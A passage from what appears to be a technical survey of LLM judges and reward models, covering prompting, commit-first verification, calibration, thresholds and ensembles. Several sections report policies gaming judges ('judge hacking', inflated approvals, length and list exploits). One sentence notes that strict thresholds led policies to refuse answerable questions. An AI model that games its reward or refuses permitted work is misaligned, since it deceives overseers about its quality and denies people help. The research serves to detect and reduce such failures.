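The detailed criteria came from an earlier project and told the judge, for example, that an agent asked for the most-searched items should sort by number of searches. They raised TNR to 53%, but TPR fell by about as much, so the judge mostly became stricter. (That prompt also showed the judge only the last screenshot, so the comparison isn't exact.)

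Zhou found an extreme case of the same trade-off when Llama-3.1-8B judged programs. Under a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs differed by at most 10 points (TPR − FPR), so neither prompt produced a useful judge. When this judge chose among 16 programs per problem, the share it approved was 11 points below the true pass rate under the strict prompt and 72 points above it under the more balanced one.

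### Detailed prompts and the direction of errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also studied binary verdicts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and ten models classified each answer as correct or incorrect. Each model judged with three prompts of increasing length and two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 60 designs. Every judge saw the correct answer, so it only had to check whether the two answers matched.

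The designs were 96.5% accurate on average, and neither prompt length nor reasoning effort had much effect on accuracy. But wrong approvals fell from 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, which had detailed instructions, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

These percentages are shares of a small number of errors. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers. About 17 of them would be wrong approvals and 4 wrong rejections with the short prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the long one. The longer prompt therefore replaced some wrong approvals with wrong rejections and hardly reduced the total.

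The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong approvals. The Gemini judge may have favoured answers from a related model. The labels are not fully independent of the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed.

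Repeatedly revising a judge against human labels can improve it more than generic changes do. Rosset and colleagues began with a judge for computer-use agents that agreed with people hardly more often than chance. After 32 rounds of experiments, its kappa was about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They changed the judge's structure as well as its wording, and needed human verdicts to tell which changes helped.

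### Judging plausibility instead of correctness

Zhou's diagnosis explains why so many prompts fail. A judge given no reference answer tends to rate how plausible a candidate looks instead of working out the correct answer and checking the candidate against it. Wrong answers that resemble right ones therefore pass.

In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge, the original Qwen3-4B, accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers, although it could solve nearly all the problems when it reasoned. The prompt already included an instruction to solve each problem independently. When Zhou added a firmer instruction to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

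Andrade and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about agents. Their judges could describe how to buy the cheapest product on a website, but didn't apply this when judging a run that skipped the price comparison. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the judge's TNR on web runs was 44% with a web search tool and 47% without it.

Andrade and colleagues suggest two deeper causes, though they tested neither. Models may fail to retrieve what they know when a prompt presents the information in an unhelpful way, and training on human approval may teach them to confuse truth with what pleases people. If the diagnosis is right, a judge should improve when it commits to something before the candidate can influence it. Two methods test this prediction.

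### Self-Grounded Verification

Andrade and colleagues call their method Self-Grounded Verification. It uses two calls to the model:

1. The judge receives the task and the first screenshot, which shows the starting point, but none of the agent's actions. It describes how people typically accomplish such tasks.
2. The judge receives the task, the whole run and its own description. It reasons about the run and gives a verdict.

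In symbols, if k is the description and "~" means "sampled from",

k ~ P(description | task, first screenshot)

verdict ~ P(verdict | task, whole run, criteria, k).

The first distribution doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the description can't be shaped to justify the agent's actions. In the shopping example, the judge rejected the run in the second call because the agent had not compared prices. Similarly, in the robot version, the judge first predicts what the scene should look like at the current time step, then compares the prediction with the camera image.

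Self-Grounded Verification raised TNR for all 14 model configurations, by 8 to 25 points. TPR fell by 1 to 6 points for 13 of them and rose by 3 for OpenAI's o1. The table covers web and desktop runs together, and each cell gives the value before and after:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | TPR − FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% | 30 → 41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 36 → 57 |
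| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% | 36 → 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% → 89% | 51% → 70% | 44 → 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% | 54 → 65 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 64 → 72 |

Unlike the detailed criteria, the method improved the judges' ability to tell successes from failures. Part of the drop in TPR may not be a real loss, because the two-step judge rejected some runs that the scripts passed too easily, such as those in which the agent bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest. In other cases the judge was too demanding. For example, one user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge insisted on the cheapest option across both states.

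Most of the gain came from asking for the description and the verdict in separate calls. When Andrade and colleagues asked for both in a single reply, TNR on web runs was 49%, barely above the ordinary judge's 47%. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised it to 67%, and a special prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. In the single reply, the model had already seen the run and tended to write a description that fitted it.

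The description doesn't have to be very good. TNR was still 69% when a weaker model wrote it and 68% when the researchers added random noise to it. Web search during the first call lowered TNR to 65%. Three descriptions from different model families gave the best result, with a TNR of 76% and a TPR of 82%, while three from the same model left TNR at 70%.

The best judge in the table still accepted 13% of failed runs, and the weakest accepted 49%. Andrade and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors to poor vision. In one run, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in an image, and a description of how to do the task can't correct a miscount.

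### Answering before comparing

For questions with a definite answer, a judge can commit itself to more than a general description. The 2023 paper on MT-Bench had already tried asking the judge to answer the question before grading, and also generating the judge's answer separately and showing it to the judge as a reference. Zhou's commit-first method makes the verdict depend on that answer:

1. The judge sees the question and the candidate, but must write its own answer, in the form "My answer: …", before it compares anything.
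2. The method approves the candidate only if the two answers match exactly.

In a stricter variant, called blind solving, the judge doesn't see the candidate at all until it has answered. The table shows how Qwen3-4B treated the trained policy's wrong answers:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the candidate | 89% |
| Recompute, then score, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Commit to an answer, then compare | 1.2% |
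| Solve blind, then compare | 1.0% |

The first three figures come from the sample of 128 questions, which contained about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one of them. Blind solving was tested on all 1,319 questions, where it also accepted 97% of the correct answers. Committing first also worked for a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B. Its TPR was only 8 points above its FPR when it scored the candidates directly, but 91 points above when it committed first, with an FPR of 3.5%.

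Exact matching also blocks empty responses such as "Thought Process:", because a response without an answer has nothing to match.

### The independence bound

The low FPR follows from a simple argument. Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, and the judge accepts only if the two match. If the candidate is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes of any kind, so

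If a judge solves the problem itself and approves a candidate only when their answers match, it can approve a wrong candidate only when its own answer is also wrong. This limits its false positive rate (FPR): FPR = P(judge's answer matches the candidate | candidate is wrong) ≤ P(judge's answer is wrong | candidate is wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy, where solving accuracy is measured on the problems with wrong candidates.

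Solving accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, which are often harder than average. With Zhou's figure of 93%, the FPR can't exceed 7%. The measured FPR is lower, at 1.2%, because when the judge is also wrong, it usually makes a different mistake from the policy. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of a model might, the FPR can approach 7%.

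The same reasoning gives the TPR. A correct candidate passes only if the judge also finds the correct answer, so the TPR equals the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got right. A judge that solved 60% of those would reject 40% of the correct answers.

The bound also implies that if a judge told to solve the problem first has an FPR above its own error rate, the candidate must have influenced its answer. The judge with the recompute prompt had an FPR of 71.9%, about ten times the bound, so it can't have followed the instruction to solve the problem independently and accept only a matching answer.

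Part of the contrast may have another explanation. Zhou's standard judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its reply format put the score before the explanation, so it had little room to work out the answer. If the recompute prompt had the same limits, some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning and not from answering first. Extra reasoning probably doesn't explain all of it, because the single-call judge in the agent experiment also wrote a description and reasoned before its verdict, and it still did much worse than the two-call version.

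### Using the judge's answer as a reward

Zhou repeated the self-play training with a reward based on blind solving. In three runs of two rounds each, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward prevented approval from inflating but didn't make the policy better at maths.

The result was similar when Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B the blind solver. In all three repetitions, approval stayed within one question of the true number of correct answers, and the FPR was about 0.5%. Zhou also gave Qwen3-4B the wrong answers from two runs in which the ordinary reward had inflated approval. It accepted 62% and 64% of them when it scored them directly, and 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems first. (The blind solver used its reasoning mode with up to 2,048 tokens, so extra reasoning may explain part of this difference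 as well.)

In effect, the judge writes an answer key and the policy trains to match it. This makes the reward much harder to exploit, since a wrong answer earns nothing extra for being more persuasive. But the key is wrong wherever the judge's own solution is wrong. The policy in these experiments was easy to supervise because it had to answer without reasoning, while the judge solved nearly every problem.

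### When the judge can't produce the answer

Programming is a harder task, and correct programs rarely match word for word, so Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm before scoring each candidate. The independence bound doesn't apply here because the judge still decides whether the candidate is good enough.

Zhou again measured the gap between approval and the true pass rate when the judge chose among 16 programs. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, and the gap for Qwen3-14B was about the same, at 0.225. For Qwen3-1.7B the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. Asking for a complete runnable program instead of a sketch made little difference for Qwen3-8B (0.231) and widened the gap further for Qwen3-1.7B (0.664).

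*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets judges of factual answers search the web when they are unsure and abstain if they are still unsure afterwards. This addresses missing knowledge, but the agents' judges in the earlier web search test already had enough information to describe the task.

Open-ended work, such as a business presentation, has no single answer, so a judge can't write its own version in advance and demand an exact match. Zhou proposes having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests before it sees the candidate, but leaves this to future work. Self-Grounded Verification is the closest method with measured error rates, but it doesn't bound the FPR. A rubric fixed in advance would also have loopholes, as the attacks on model-written rubrics showed.

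Another option is to hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. *DeepPresenter* (2026), which describes a system for making slides, found that when an agent checks its drafts in the same context in which it made them, checking gets mixed up with self-justification. To create training examples, it therefore gives the draft to a separate critic, which looks for defects such as low contrast and suggests corrections. The critic doesn't see the agent's reasons for its choices, but it still sees the finished slide before it has set any standard for a good one.

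## Calibration and stricter thresholds

A developer who can't improve a judge's verdicts can still adjust them, using a sample of work that people have labelled. Researchers call several such adjustments "calibration". One corrects an average, such as the share of an agent's runs that succeeded, without changing the individual verdicts. Another rescales the judge's confidence, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. A third moves the acceptance threshold, the score a candidate needs to pass. An adjustment that works well for reporting results may have no effect when the verdicts are used as rewards.

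### Correcting a success rate

As shown earlier, a judge approves a share s·TPR + (1 − s)·(1 − TNR) of all candidates, where s is the share that is correct. Solving for s gives the corrected success rate:

s = (approved + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Their example is a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. Its uncorrected approval rate overstates the success rate of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for better models. If the judge approves 30% of a model's answers, the corrected success rate is zero, since it would approve 30% of answers even if all were wrong.

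The denominator is Youden's index, and when it is small, the formula magnifies measurement errors. For a judge of student feedback with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the denominator is 0.21, so a one-point error in the approval rate moves the estimate by almost five points. An approval rate of 94% gives a corrected success rate of 90.5%, and 95% gives 95.2%. A one-point error in the TPR shifts the estimate by more than four points, while the same error in the TNR shifts it by only about a third of a point, because so few of the items are invalid.

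The correction also requires human labels, which the developer could instead average to estimate the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and averaging the labels gave the less variable estimate for all seven. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the correction was less variable with GPT-4.1 Mini. Their formula implies that, for a judge with equal TPR and TNR, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can be less variable than the average. For the student feedback, it implies that the corrected estimate would need about 16 times as many labels as a plain average to be equally precise, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

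### Reusing labels from older models

The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist. Jain and colleagues had human labels for feedback from six models and wanted to estimate, without more labelling, how often other models' feedback was valid. Labelling five of the six sets had taken about 200 hours.

The regression applies the approval formula to every pair of judge and model at once. Fourteen judges grading fourteen models give 196 approval rates. The regression fits 42 numbers to these rates: a success rate for each model, and a TPR and a TNR for each judge. The approval rates alone can't determine these numbers, because lenient judges and good models produce similar rates. The human labels are therefore used to constrain the estimates, and the regression penalises errors in TNR ten times as heavily as errors in TPR.

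Jain and colleagues tested the regression by fitting it with some of the labelled sets and estimating the success rates of the rest. With no labelled sets, the maximum error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one, the regression matched their best voting rule, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

When five sets are used, only one is left to test on, so the 1.2 points are an average over six single estimates. The test was also fairly easy, because five of the six models had success rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing the average of the other five sets would have missed by only 2.3 points on average.

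### When the error rates move

Both methods assume that a judge has the same TPR and TNR on the new work as on the labelled work, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues show that, as long as these rates stay the same, the formula still works when the new work contains a different share of correct answers, a difference that biases several competing methods.

In an appendix, Andrade and colleagues report how one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, treated three agents on the same web tasks. It rejected 63% of failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 47% of those by the stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its TPR also differed, at 80%, 84% and 90%. Suppose a developer had measured the judge on the GPT-4o agent and then used those rates for the strongest one, whose runs the judge approved 70% of the time. The corrected success rate would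 be

(0.70 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.63 − 1) = 77%.

The agent actually succeeded in 47% of its runs, so the correction would have made the estimate worse.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder to avoid because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies on grade-school maths with judges that saw no reference answer. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, while accuracy on other problems stayed flat or fell. If a judge is better than chance, it can accept more answers without a gain in accuracy only if its TPR or FPR rises, so rates measured before training no longer apply.

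### Why the correction cancels in a reward

The same formula can turn each verdict into a corrected reward, (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 60%, an acceptance becomes +1.14 and a rejection becomes −1.71. On average, correct responses then receive a reward of 1 and flawed ones receive 0, as they would from a perfect judge.

GRPO undoes this. If the corrected reward is c·r + b, with c positive, the group's mean becomes c·mean + b and its standard deviation c·SD, so

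A = (c·r + b − c·mean − b) / (c·SD) = (r − mean) / SD.

The six accepted responses in the earlier group of eight, including the flawed ones, therefore keep their advantage of +0.58. A yes-or-no verdict allows only two rewards, so any correction that uses only the verdict and still rewards acceptance more than rejection has this form and cancels out.

In best-of-N selection, an even wider range of corrections makes no difference, because any strictly increasing function of the score leaves the candidates in the same order. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 sets of expert scores to fit isotonic regressions, flexible curves that never decrease, to the scores of three language-model judges. The judges had been stricter than the experts, and the correction removed the average difference. This makes the reported scores more accurate, but it can't move a good diagnosis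 above a bad one that the same judge had scored higher.

With graded scores, a curved correction can still affect GRPO. Suppose three responses score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle one is slightly above the mean of 0.57, so training makes it more likely. If calibration changes the scores to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean becomes 0.4 and training makes the middle response less likely. But the order hasn't changed, so a flawed response that outscored a correct one still outscores it.

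### Noise-corrected rewards in training

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) recognise in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the correction cancels. They also replace the divisor, which is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, with an estimate of what it would be if the rewards were correct. This changes how much each prompt counts in training, but not which responses to a prompt have a positive advantage.

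They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with two reward models, whose scores they converted to yes-or-no rewards. The table gives the accuracy after training:

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected reward only | Corrected reward and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The full method did best with both. But El Mansouri and colleagues argue that correcting only the reward leaves every advantage unchanged, so the first two columns should be the same. They differ by 3.7 points in one row and 0.8 in the other, probably because of chance differences between runs. The full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than the 3.7-point difference.

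Their biggest gain came with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. With this variant, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, in this case 1.7. In plain gradient descent, a developer would get the same updates by multiplying the learning rate by 1.7 and dividing the weight of the drift penalty by the same number. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected policy scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for one trained on clean rewards. Larger updates might explain that gap, but removing bias can't.

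The reward models' error rates were measured on wrong answers made by altering correct ones, for example by changing numbers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the reward models may miss more of them.

*SetGRPO* (2026) starts with cases where two gradings of the same group of responses disagree. Changing one reward shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, and so changes every advantage in the group. If the judge accepts seven of eight responses instead of six, the advantage of the original six falls from 0.58 to 0.38. SetGRPO estimates these linked changes together and tries to keep the updates whose direction is the same under both gradings.

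### Choosing a threshold

Moving the threshold does change individual verdicts. Suppose a judge scores 100 candidates from 0 to 10, and half of them are correct:

| Accept scores of | Correct work accepted (TPR) | Flawed work accepted (FPR) | Correct among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 7 or more | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 9 or more | 50% | 10% | 83% |

Raising the threshold makes approvals more trustworthy but rejects more good work. In best-of-N selection with plenty of candidates, 9 is the best of these thresholds, because when one correct candidate is rejected, another will usually pass. With a single candidate, a threshold of 9 would reject half of the good work. For GRPO, if the errors were random, the advantage of correct responses over flawed ones would be 0.62 at a threshold of 5, 0.82 at 7 and 0.87 at 9, so most of the gain would come from raising the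 threshold from 5 to 7.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and calibrated confidence lets a developer account for this. If approving a flawed candidate is c times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the developer should accept candidates whose probability of being correct is above c/(c + 1). In the example, candidates that score 7 or 8 are correct half the time. If a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the cut-off is 75% and the developer should reject them. If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong approval, the cut-off is 33% and the developer should accept them.

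Making a judge stricter seems to matter little in training if its errors are random. Plesner and colleagues varied the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection separately while training a policy to write programs. The peak score was 0.896 when the judge accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 50% of correct ones, and 0.878 when those rates were swapped. With rates of 15% and 50%, the judge that accepted more wrong programs led to the better score, 0.886 against 0.860. They ran most settings only once, and see neither kind of error as generally preferable. A real judge's rejections aren't random, though, and training with strict thresholds led some policies to refuse whole categories of questions they could answer.

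Because the number of scores that pass depends so much on the threshold, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting that number at a range of thresholds. It also recommends reporting how well a judge ranks the work separately from how far its scores are too high or too low.

### Scores that bunch at the top

A threshold can separate candidates only if their scores differ. Andrade and colleagues asked their judge to rate its confidence in each web run from 1 to 10, and 74% of the runs scored in the top tenth of the scale.

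They then applied Platt scaling, which converts a stated probability p into

p′ = σ(a·log(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry loss and labelled data determine a and b. They fitted it on 605 runs, chose the threshold that gave the highest Youden's index on those runs, and tested it on the others. TNR rose only from 37% to 40%, and TPR stayed at 92%. The crowded group had moved together from above 90% to between 50% and 60%. This was a more honest estimate, but it still didn't separate the successes in the group from the failures. The AUROC was 0.65 before and after, as it has to be when a correction keeps the order.

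Isotonic regression left the same 74% of runs together. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which calibrated the combined scores of several judges, found that isotonic regression also memorises the labelled examples if the scores take only a few values. It calls Platt scaling the most robust default because that method has only two parameters to fit.

Calibration did better when Andrade and colleagues took eight verdicts on each run and used the share of "success" verdicts as the probability. These results are for a representative third of the web tasks, so they differ slightly from those for the full set:

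| Method | TPR | TNR | TPR − FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 92% | 41% | 33 |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 93% | 40% | 33 |
| Eight verdicts, calibrated, cut-off of 50% | 86% | 57% | 43 |
| Eight verdicts, calibrated, tuned cut-off | 77% | 68% | 45 |
| One verdict with Self-Grounded Verification | 84% | 71% | 55 |

A majority vote over the eight verdicts treats five approvals the same as eight, while the calibrated judge can require closer agreement. Even so, the calibrated judge with the tuned cut-off accepted 32% of failed runs and rejected 23% of successful ones. Andrade and colleagues describe these conditions as nearly ideal, with 605 reliable labels from the same kind of task. Their two-step prompt did better without any labels.

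### Corrections that depend on the content

A correction must use information beyond the judge's score to rank a correct candidate above a flawed one that the judge prefers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces one such method, CaLLM, for judges that compare two responses. It uses multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of cases at once, such as comparisons where the first response is much longer.

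Suppose a judge is 70% confident in the first response in each of two comparisons. In one comparison, the responses are equally long, and people agree with the judge in 70% of similar cases. In the other, the first response is far longer, and people agree in only 45% of similar cases. Ordinary calibration has to treat the two comparisons alike because the stated confidence is the same. Multicalibration can keep the confidence at 70% when the lengths are equal and lower it to 45% when the first response is far longer, which changes the verdict there to the second response.

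CaLLM works in four steps:

1. The judge states its confidence that the first response is better.
2. A language model, which can be the same one that serves as the judge, turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the result.
4. A program trained on human preferences uses this result and the judge's confidence to produce a corrected confidence.

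The developer doesn't have to name the groups, because the program searches for patterns in the judge's errors. It can miss a bias that the numbers don't capture, so CaLLM also has a version that receives the position, relative length and model family of the responses directly.

On five sets of human preferences, CaLLM raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on average. It also lowered log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, by 24%. On the largest set, with 73,900 comparisons of responses to safety-related requests, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. CaLLM reduced miscalibration by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Naming the groups cut the remaining miscalibration linked to length by roughly a third.

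These gains depend on a lot of labelled data. CaLLM used four fifths of each dataset for training, and the largest datasets generally gained the most. It learns from people's preferences and the content of the responses, which makes it close to a small reward model, so some of the improvement may come from learning what people like rather than from correcting the judge. Nobody has tested CaLLM on single candidates or in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit weaknesses in the correction.

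### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on calibrated probabilities. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge from Qwen3.8-27B. An added component reads the model's internal state and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without the judge writing a reply. The judge does this twice, with the options in opposite orders. The reward is the average of the two probabilities, adjusted by Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled responses.

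They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on competition maths problems, changing only the reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, 76.9% with the answer key and about 72.9% with random rewards. A good judge without a reference answer therefore matched the answer key here, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting it over the 100 steps.

The experiment doesn't show that calibration was responsible, because no run used an uncalibrated judge. The closest comparison was a judge built on the same Qwen model that went through the same calibration but read its probabilities in the usual way, from the likelihood of each answer option. The new judge had a lower average calibration error during training, 0.074 against 0.141. But Agnihotri and Kapoor report only partial support for their prediction that the new judge would also train a better policy.

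On problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy trained on these problems reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it to the overconfidence, but an equal overestimate for every response would cancel in the advantage. If the judge did cause the difference, it must have overrated some responses more than others.

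Calibrating on the wrong sample can leave the harmful errors in place. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives two cases. In the first, the judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely produces. Labels on the original model's outputs miss this error, so a policy trained against the recalibrated judge still moves towards the overrated outputs. Labels on the outputs of a policy already trained against the judge expose the error, because that policy has learned to produce them. In the second case, the judge underrates typical outputs. Labels on the original model's outputs reveal this error, but labels on the trained policy's outputs can miss it because that policy has moved away from typical outputs. The paper proposes sampling from an "envelope", a distribution that covers the error in both cases. The judge that accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer resembles the first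 case, since a sample of ordinary answers would hardly ever have included that response.

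## Ensembles of judges and reward models

If one judge accepts too much flawed work, a developer can use an ensemble, which combines the scores or verdicts of several judges. The developer hopes that the judges will make different mistakes, so that when one overrates a response, the others outvote it.

A majority vote reduces errors if the judges err independently and each is usually right. If five judges each accept 20% of flawed candidates, a majority accepts only about 6%. But if each judge accepts more than half of flawed candidates, voting increases errors, even when they are independent. For example, if each of the five accepts 60%, a majority accepts 68%.

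### Combining rules

Suppose five reward models score two responses out of 10. Response A gets 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, and response B gets 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6. The voting rules count a score of 5 or more as a vote to accept.

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Median | 8 | 7 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Majority vote | Accepted | Accepted |
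| Veto by one | Rejected | Accepted |

The mean and the median rank A higher, while the minimum and the penalty for disagreement rank B higher. The two cautious rules avoid a mistake if the score of 2 for A reflects a real flaw, but they reject the better response if that score was wrong. A veto can also require objections from several judges, so that a single faulty judge can't reject good work.

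### Reward models that differ only by their random seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three of these rules in an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preference data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels. In some experiments they made 25% of these labels wrong, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

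With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or subtracted a penalty for variance. Using the mean also prevented a fall when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. All three rules gave higher final gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

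Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance reduced the fall in the gold score, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original policy. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance among the scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently found responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

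Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three scoring layers also counters overoptimisation and needs fewer computing resources.

### Members with different pretraining

Two models built on the same pretrained model may share weaknesses. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and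 writing factually accurate news summaries.

Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on outputs that the policy had optimised. For the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. The responses that one model scored highest also scored well with models that shared its pretraining, but significantly lower with the others.

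Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. They graded the results with a larger reward model and a prompted language model. For Reddit summaries, the larger reward model rated the best-of-N selection above the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble shared its pretraining, and 90% when the ensemble differed in pretraining. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered little. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

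The Bradley–Terry loss usually used to train these models fixes only the differences between scores, so the lowest of five scores might reflect a model's low baseline rather than a flaw in the response. To make scores comparable across models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

In reinforcement learning, the score from the larger reward model still fell in some runs while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. But every ensemble still had some loopholes. The share of assistant responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, while the factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

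The ensemble didn't prevent these habits because all its members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. All five reward models extended this pattern to summaries much longer than any in that data, so their scores agreed but were wrong.

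Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a result consistent with both studies. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, a policy optimised against it approaches the performance of one optimised against the gold reward. But the policy can exploit an error that the models share, however many models there are.

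### A veto for four judges out of fourteen

Ensembles of prompted judges have the same limits. In the study of feedback to programming students, Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid items. A veto rule that needed only four objections to reject an item rejected 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

The veto would have done much better if the judges' errors had been independent. Fourteen independent judges that each accept 96% of valid items and reject 25% of invalid ones would, under the same rule, reject 48% of the invalid items and only 0.2% of the valid ones. The actual ensemble rejected 4.5% of the valid items. Most of its judges had a TNR below 25%, which partly explains why it caught fewer invalid items. But it could hardly have rejected so many valid items unless several judges often objected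 to the same ones.

The veto was also less sensitive to missing verdicts. A majority needs eight approvals, so a valid item can fail because some judges' replies were unreadable. Under the veto, a missing verdict doesn't count as an objection. When Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate how often each model's feedback was valid, the largest error across the six labelled models was 17.6 percentage points with the worst single judge and 14.8 with the majority. Standardising labels and matching misaligned replies reduced the share of missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5%, and the majority's largest error to 4.8 points. The veto's largest error on the repaired data was 2.8 points.

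The researchers needed human labels to find that four objections worked best, and the best number may differ for other judges. Even at this setting, more than two thirds of the invalid items passed.

### Effective votes

One number can describe how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Mark each judge as 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of judges across items. Then n judges are worth

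effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of n judges have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging five judges therefore reduces the variance only as much as averaging 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent judges.

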